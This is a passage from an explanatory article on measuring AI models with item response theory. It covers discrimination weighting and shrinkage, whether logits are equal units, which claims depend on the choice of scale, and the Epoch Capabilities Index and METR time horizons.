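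After adjusting for the overall difficulty of each language, 48% of the tested problems were also significantly easier or harder than in English. The average shift in difficulty was 1.14 logits. Evaluators should therefore retest English item parameters before using them for another language.

The study also shows a practical drawback of relying on discriminations. Dhar and colleagues selected the most informative half of the items in each part of Global MMLU, a translated knowledge test. They then checked how well pass rates on those items reproduced the full ranking of models left out of the calibration. The median rank correlation was 1.00 when they selected items with the Rasch model, 0.83 with the 2PL, 0.69 with the 3PL and about 0.70 when they selected items at random. The target was a ranking by pass rate, which may favour the Rasch selection, but the extra parameters didn't help with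 this task.

### Equal weights or estimated weights

Psychologists faced a similar choice long before IRT, when they combined several test scores to predict success in a job or at school. *The Early Roots of Statistical Learning in the Psychometric Literature* (de Rooij, Pratiwi and colleagues, 2019) describes how Edward Cureton argued in 1951 that equal weights would probably predict better in a second sample than weights estimated in the first. Wainer claimed in 1976 that equal weights were beneficial in almost any circumstances. Pruzek and Frederick replied in 1978 that this was true only in very limited circumstances.

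Both sides were describing a trade of bias against variance. Equal weights are biased if some items really are better than others, but they have no variance, because they don't depend on the sample. Estimated weights have less bias and more variance. In the same year as Pruzek and Frederick's reply, Darlington worked out how far to shrink an estimate to minimize its expected squared error. Applied to the gap between an item's estimated discrimination and the average, his formula says to multiply the gap by

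s = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true discriminations and σ is the standard error of an estimate. If σ is much larger than τ, s is close to 0 and the items get nearly equal weights. If σ is much smaller, s is close to 1 and the estimates hardly change.

The next table shows the share of the information about θ that each kind of weighting keeps, compared with weighting by perfectly known discriminations. The true discriminations average 1, all the items have difficulties close to the AI model's trait level, and σ comes from the standard errors given earlier.

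| Spread of true discriminations (τ) | AI models used for calibration | Equal weights | Estimated weights | Shrunken weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100 | 96% | 94% | 98% |
| 0.2 | 1,000 | 96% | 99% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 80% | 95% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 80% | 99% | 99% |

Equal weights beat estimated ones only in the first row, where the items are similar and there are few models. If the items differ a lot, 100 independent models are enough to make weighting worthwhile. Errors on different items partly cancel, so the case for equal weights is weaker than the size of the individual errors might suggest.

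That cancelling fails if one discrimination estimate is far too high. Suppose 100 items all have a true discrimination of 1, and calibration estimates 99 of them exactly but the last as 20. The weighted total then keeps only 28% of the information, whereas a plain sum keeps all of it. An evaluator who won't use a prior or some other limit on the discriminations is safer with the pass rate.

Shrinking discriminations towards equality works best in every row, although in practice an analyst has to estimate τ. The tenfold range of fitted discriminations in the safety study is a poor guide to τ, because estimation error widens the range of fitted values. The log-normal prior that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used also shrinks discriminations, by pulling them towards a common range.

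de Rooij and colleagues tried the same idea on a questionnaire about how people regulate their emotions. They predicted symptoms from the total score plus each subscale's deviation from the person's average, and penalized only the deviations. A strong penalty leaves a plain sum, and a weak one lets the subscales have different weights. They found that shrinking towards equal weights improved the predictions. Their weights were chosen to predict an outcome, so the result supports the method more than any particular weighting of benchmark items.

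### Calibration needs item-level results

Calibration requires each model's response to each item, so a leaderboard that lists only pass rates is not enough. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) describes the cost of collecting such data as a frequent bottleneck for IRT research on language models, and offers a shared repository and a common format. Its own IRT analysis uses three datasets from the repository and a response model whose only item parameter is difficulty.

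Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data* that evaluators should release results for every item, and they have started a repository called OpenEval. They want these data mainly to find out whether benchmarks measure what they are supposed to. Item-level results are also useful for analyzing pass rates, because evaluators need them to find wrong answer keys, calculate clustered standard errors, or compare two models on the items both have answered.

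An evaluator who worries that developers could train on published questions can keep the questions private and release only the table of passes and failures, with a number for each item and a label for each group of related items. Other researchers could then repeat the calibration with different software, or leave out a family of models, and see whether the ranking changes.

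## How far apart are two scores? Intervals on the two scales

Suppose one AI model improves from 50% to 60% on a benchmark and another improves from 85% to 95%. The gains are equal if the evaluator only cares about the pool of items behind the benchmark, because each model now passes ten more items in every hundred. How much each model gained in some underlying trait depends on how hard the items are and on which curve the analyst assumes between the trait and the chance of passing. The data may not show which curve is right.

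### From theta to the pass rate

An AI model's expected pass rate is the average height of the items' response curves at the model's θ. The table shows the expected pass rate for two tests of five Rasch items.

| θ | All five items at b = 0 | Items at b = −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 67% |
| 2 | 88% | 81% |
| 3 | 95% | 91% |

When the items are equally hard, each extra logit adds less to the pass rate than the one before, first 23 percentage points, then 15, then 7. With mixed difficulties the gains are 17, 14 and 10 points, so the relation is closer to linear. This is because an item's curve is steepest at its own difficulty, and a model that already passes nearly all the easy items is just reaching the steep part of the hard items' curves.

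The same pass rates therefore correspond to different distances on different tests. The next table gives the two ten-point gains in logits for four sets of Rasch items.

| Difficulties of the items | From 50% to 60% | From 85% to 95% |
|---|---|---|
| All at 0 | 0.41 | 1.21 |
| −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 | 0.59 | 1.36 |
| Spread evenly from −10 to 10 | 2.00 | 2.41 |
| Half at −3, half at 3 | 1.67 | 1.35 |

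The gain near the top is usually larger, but a very wide spread of difficulties makes the two gains similar. On the last test, the gain from 50% to 60% is larger because there are no items of medium difficulty, so a model at 50% has to improve a lot before it starts passing the hard half. If the two halves were at about −2.6 and 2.6 instead, the gains would be nearly equal, at 1.33 and 1.35 logits.

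Few benchmark designers choose difficulties with this in mind. The essay *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* uses FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems, to show how this affects claims about progress. A gain of 20 percentage points could mean that a new training method improved mathematical ability in general, or that the model learned one skill that let it solve 60 similar problems.

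### Scores close to 100%

When items are equally hard, one percentage point equals about 0.04 logits at a pass rate of 50%, 0.21 at 95% and 1 at 99%. Two AI models at θ = 5 and θ = 7 would pass 99.3% and 99.9% of items with b = 0, while models at θ = 0 and θ = 2, also two logits apart, would pass 50% and 88%. Differences between pass rates shrink in the same way near 0%.

Converting scores to logits stretches both the differences and the noise near the top. On 100 items, going from 98 passes to 99 raises the Rasch estimate by 0.70 logits, and the standard error at 99 passes is about 1.0. Going from 50 passes to 51 raises it by 0.04, with a standard error of 0.20.

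Without a prior, a perfect score has no finite estimate of θ, because its likelihood keeps rising as θ increases. The likelihood of passing all 100 items is 0.008 at θ = 3, 0.51 at θ = 5 and 0.91 at θ = 7. A perfect score does support a lower limit, since a model below θ = 3.5 would get one less than 5% of the time. Two models with perfect scores could be any distance apart, and finding out which is better would require harder items.

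Wrong answer keys can hide this problem. If 3% of the keys are wrong, a model that answers every item correctly scores about 97%. A Rasch analysis of equally hard items would then put the model at θ = 3.5, as if it had missed those items because they were difficult.

### Two gains that change places

Suppose two developers each try a new training method and test their models on 1,000 equally hard items.

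| | Before | After | Gain in percentage points | Gain in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model F | 50% | 65% | 15 | 0.62 |
| Model G | 88% | 96% | 8 | 1.19 |

F gained more in percentage points, but G gained more in logits. Sampling error is unlikely to explain this reversal, because the difference between the gains is more than twice its standard error on both scales. F's odds of passing rose from 1 to 1.86, while G's more than tripled, from 7.3 to 24. G's failure rate fell by two thirds, compared with 30% for F.

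The same numbers could come from one training method applied to a weak model and a strong one. A researcher using percentage points would report that the method helps weak models more, while one using logits would report that it helps strong models more. We could call one of them right only if we had a reason to think that equal steps on that researcher's scale are equal amounts of the trait.

### The case for logits as equal units

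In the Rasch model, a gap of one logit between two models multiplies the odds of passing by the same factor on every item. The gap in percentage points varies by item. Between models at θ = 0 and θ = 1, it is 23 points on an item with b = 0 and only 3 points on an item with b = 4. An evaluator who uses logits can state the distance between two models without naming the items, as long as the items fit the Rasch model. Rasch called this independence from the choice of items specific objectivity.

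Perline, Wright and Wainer, in *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement* (1979), add an argument from measurement theory. Luce and Tukey showed in 1964 that a scale can have equal units even if the quantities it measures can't be combined. Weights have equal units because we can press two lumps of clay together and check that their weights add up. We can't combine two people's abilities like this, so psychologists once concluded that they could only rank people.

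Their theory, additive conjoint measurement, starts with a table that has a row for each test taker, a column for each item, and the chance of passing in each cell. If some increasing transformation turns every chance into the sum of a number for its row and a number for its column, then under some technical conditions the numbers for the rows are fixed except for the choice of zero and unit, as on the Celsius scale. The Rasch model has this form because the log-odds of passing are θ plus the item's easiness, −b.

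Whether such a transformation exists is partly testable. This invented table of pass rates fails one test, known as double cancellation.

| | Hard item | Medium item | Easy item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak models | 10% | 30% | 40% |
| Middling models | 25% | 45% | 75% |
| Strong models | 50% | 70% | 90% |

Weak models do better on the medium item (30%) than middling models do on the hard one (25%). If the effects of model and item add, replacing the hard item with the medium one must help more than replacing a weak model with a middling one. Similarly, middling models do better on the easy item (75%) than strong models do on the medium one (70%), so the step from medium to easy must help more than the step from middling to strong. Together, these imply that weak models should do better on the easy item than strong models do on the hard one. But the weak models score 40% and the strong models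 50%, so no transformation can make this table additive, even though better models do better on every item.

Perline and colleagues applied the test to two sets of real data. One recorded nine facts about 490 released prisoners, such as whether they had finished school, and scored each as a pass or a fail. The other contained about 1,100 Danish recruits' results on an intelligence test that Rasch had analysed. On the more demanding version of the double cancellation test, 24% of the testable cases failed for the prisoners and 11% for the recruits. An earlier study they use as a baseline had failure rates between 0.2% and 2.6%.

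They also ran a program that searched for the increasing transformation that made the table most nearly additive. Its scores for people correlated with the Rasch scores at 0.997 for the prisoners and 0.990 for the recruits. These correlations are weak evidence that logits are equal units, because two increasing scales for the same people usually correlate highly. The correlation was also higher for the prisoners, whose data fitted worse.

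Some of the double cancellation failures may be noise, because a few of the pass rates came from groups of 10 or 15 people. Domingue (2014), in *Evaluating the Equal-Interval Hypothesis with Test Score Scales*, studied a Bayesian version of the check that allows for such noise, and applied it to a reading test designed to have equal intervals. A later study, *Applying Bayesian checks of cancellation axioms for interval scaling in limited samples*, notes that researchers often assume interval scales but rarely verify them, and examines such checks with 250 and 1,000 test takers. Many sets of AI models used for calibration have fewer than 250 models.

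### Other scales that fit equally well

In *The 'Ability' Scale in Item Characteristic Curve Theory*, Frederic Lord (1974) gives a practical reason to replace θ with another scale. He found that harder items tended to have higher discriminations in all six datasets he examined. He removed this correlation by stretching the upper part of the ability scale and reshaping the response curves to match. Every predicted probability stayed the same, so the new scale, ω, fitted the answers exactly as well as θ did.

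Ballou's *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement* (2009) gives the formula from Lord's 1975 article for converting θ to ω. Up to a choice of unit, ω = −0.27 + 1.1694θ + 0.2252θ² + 0.0286θ³. The step from θ = 2 to θ = 3 is twice as long on the ω scale as the step from θ = 0 to θ = 1. Lord saw "no firm basis for preferring the θ scale to the ω scale" as a measure of ability.

The same can be done with any increasing function. Rasch's original formula, ξ / (ξ + δ), uses ξ = e^θ, so models at θ = 0, 1 and 2 have proficiencies of 1, 2.7 and 7.4. We could even use the pass rate on a reference item with b = 0 as the trait scale. Calling this rate π, the chance of passing an item of difficulty b is

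P = π / (π + (1 − π)e^b)

This is the Rasch model with different labels on the axis. No set of answers could be evidence for θ over π or ξ, although gains that are equal on one scale can be unequal on another.

Test takers and items combine by addition only on the θ scale, which a supporter of the Rasch model can give as a reason to prefer θ. But ξ and δ combine just as neatly by division, and the ratio of two models' ξ values is the same on every item. Additivity therefore favors θ only for someone who has already chosen addition over division. *Observations are Always Ordinal; Measurements, however, Must be Interval* makes a much stronger claim, that the Rasch model is the "necessary and sufficient" means of turning counts into linear measures.

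The argument from additivity also doesn't cover the 2PL, where response curves can cross. A model at θ = −1 has a 38% chance of passing an item with b = 0 and a = 0.5, and a 5% chance of passing one with b = 0.5 and a = 2. For a model at θ = 2, the chances are 73% and 95%, so the second item is now easier. Conjoint measurement can't establish any distances here because it first requires the items to have the same order of difficulty for every model.

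The psychologist Joel Michell objects to a more basic assumption, that mental traits are quantities. He argues that psychometricians take this for granted when they ought to test it. A trait's levels could have an order without being any definite distance apart. Ballou quotes the psychometrician Wendy Yen, who describes a child learning the names of letters one day, their sounds another day, and later the meanings of groups of letters. Yen doubts that such different achievements lie a definite number of units apart on one trait.

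Some psychometricians accept this and treat θ as a convenient summary that exists only within a response model. On that view, it makes no sense to ask whether its intervals are truly equal. Truong and Koyejo similarly note that if test items influence one another directly and share no common cause, a reasoning ability of "2.3 logits" only summarizes a pattern of answers.

When the items fit the Rasch model, the logit seems to be a sound unit for comparing chances of passing. There is much weaker evidence that one logit represents the same amount of the trait everywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026) makes a similar distinction about AI benchmarks in *General capability*. Even a perfect Rasch scale would measure how readily an AI answers the benchmark's questions, and the AI's wider ability could be almost any increasing function of that.

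### Claims that depend on the scale

Suppose a developer releases one model a year, and each is one logit better than the last.

| Year | θ | Pass rate on items with b = 0 | Odds of passing, e^θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 73% | 2.7 |
| 3 | 2 | 88% | 7.4 |
| 4 | 3 | 95% | 20.1 |

Progress is steady in logits, slowing in percentage points and accelerating in odds. For any single series of rising scores, some increasing transformation produces a straight line, and others make the series curve upward or downward.

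The choice of scale can change the findings of education research. Bond and Lang (2013), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3*, applied order-preserving transformations to the reading scores of American children in two large surveys. On the original scales, the gap between Black and white children grew during the first years of school. Plausible transformations reversed this growth in one survey and greatly reduced it in the other.

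Ballou studied value-added models, which estimate how much teachers and schools raise their pupils' scores. These models assume that a gain from 15 to 20 represents as much learning as a gain from 25 to 30. The estimates changed when he used methods that rely only on the order of the scores. However, Domingue (2012), in a dissertation also called *Evaluating the Equal-Interval Hypothesis with Test Score Scales*, found that fitting the Rasch model to certain unsuitable data compressed the lower end of the scale, but this had only small effects on simulated comparisons of schools and of educational interventions.

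The next table sorts some common claims about AI models by whether they hold on every increasing rescaling of a trait.

| Claim | Holds on every scale? |
|---|---|
| Model B has more of the trait than model A | Yes |
| A and B started level and B finished higher, so B gained more | Yes |
| Developer 2 reached developer 1's level five months later | Yes |
| A training method helps one model and harms another | Yes |
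| Two gains in different parts of the scale are equal | No |
| Progress is accelerating | No |
| A training method helps weak models more than strong ones | Not in general |
| One family of models has a higher average than another | Not in general |

The claim about weak and strong models does hold if the range of one gain contains the range of the other. A rise from 45% to 70% is larger than a rise from 50% to 60% on any scale. Researchers comparing two training methods can therefore avoid the problem by starting both from the same model.

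The family of models with the higher average θ can have the lower average pass rate. Suppose one family has models at θ = 0 and θ = 3, and another has two models at θ = 1.3. The first family has the higher average θ, 1.5 against 1.3, but its average pass rate on items with b = 0 is lower, 73% against 79%. The order of two averages is the same on every scale only if, at every trait level, the same family has at least as large a share of its models above that level as the other family does.

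### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organization Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which measures general AI capability on a scale much like that of the 2PL. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. It treats each benchmark as an item, with its own difficulty and slope, and uses a model's score on the benchmark in place of a pass or a fail. Ho and colleagues fitted the 2PL's curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Most of the possible scores were missing, but enough models had taken several benchmarks to link easy and hard ones. These links partly solve the ceiling problem, because harder benchmarks can separate models that score nearly 100% on easier ones. Epoch AI says the current index uses 41 benchmarks.

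Epoch AI scales the ECI so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, which makes one point a twentieth of the distance between those two models. The index has no maximum and no natural zero, so a model at 150 is not 15% more capable than one at 130. A one-point gain multiplies the odds of success by different factors on benchmarks with different slopes, whereas a one-logit gain in a Rasch model multiplies them by the same factor on every item.

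Epoch AI says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The data give this limited support. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100% in place of the S-shaped curve. The line had a cross-validated R-squared of 0.868 and the curve 0.864, though the curve had the better AIC. On a single benchmark, a gain from 85% to 95% equals one from 50% to 60% under the straight line but is three times as large under the curve.

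Lewis argues that the choice of curve changes the distances between particular models but has little effect on the overall picture. He found that ECI values correlate at about 0.97 with the models' ranks, so a chart of ranks would look similar. He is more concerned that the method assumes the same basic curve shape for every benchmark. If each benchmark could have its own rising curve, the models' answers would determine only their order.

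This bears on whether the index shows that AI progress has accelerated. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards, on the paper's original scale. They are cautious about this result because their method also reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average in simulations that had none. Lewis suggests another explanation, that the scale may have shifted towards the new models' strengths. Benchmarks released from 2024 onwards are about 1.5 times as discriminating on average as earlier ones, and many test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suit the reasoning models that appeared at about the same time. He calls this evidence far from conclusive, but it is a good reason not to treat the acceleration as established.

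A different scale changes the relative sizes of intervals far more. The evaluation organization METR reports a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of the time horizon rises roughly linearly with their capability score (R-squared of 0.85). On their scale, the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 1.6 times as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Lewis estimates that the ratio is about 30 when the improvements are measured in hours of work.

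Equal differences in time horizon are not necessarily equal differences in ability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 719 minutes. Lewis points out that if ability were proportional to minutes, that one update would be a greater advance than all previous progress in AI. Someone planning which tasks to delegate may still prefer minutes to ECI points, because they need to know task length.

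### When percentage points are the right unit

Percentage points are the right unit when the goal is to measure performance on the pool of items itself. If a company receives 1,000 support requests a month and the benchmark is a random sample of them, a gain of ten points means 100 more requests resolved each month, whether the model started at 50% or at 85%. Ballou similarly argues that a test score, as a count of correct answers, needs no further justification of its units, much like the score of a football game. He sees a problem with the units only when someone treats the score as a measure of achievement beyond that test.

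*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* likewise treats percentages as more acceptable when designers have sampled tasks in a principled way, as with GDPval, which is meant to be a representative sample of knowledge work. Percentage points also suit the checklist claim, because the list and its weights already set how much each item counts.

Equal numbers of items may still differ in value. If every failed request in the company's pool costs the same to fix, a ten-point gain saves the same amount of money anywhere on the scale. But if the company must check every answer until the failure rate drops below 1%, a rise from 98% to 99.5% could be worth more than a rise from 50% to 90%.

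The pool of tasks in actual use can also differ from the benchmark's pool. Suppose each benchmark item is a single step, but a customer needs jobs of 20 steps, where any failed step ruins the job. If steps fail independently, raising the pass rate per step from 50% to 60% leaves the success rate for whole jobs below 0.01%, while raising it from 85% to 95% increases that success rate from 4% to 36%. Percentage points are still the right unit for this customer, but they should be applied to the success rate for whole jobs.
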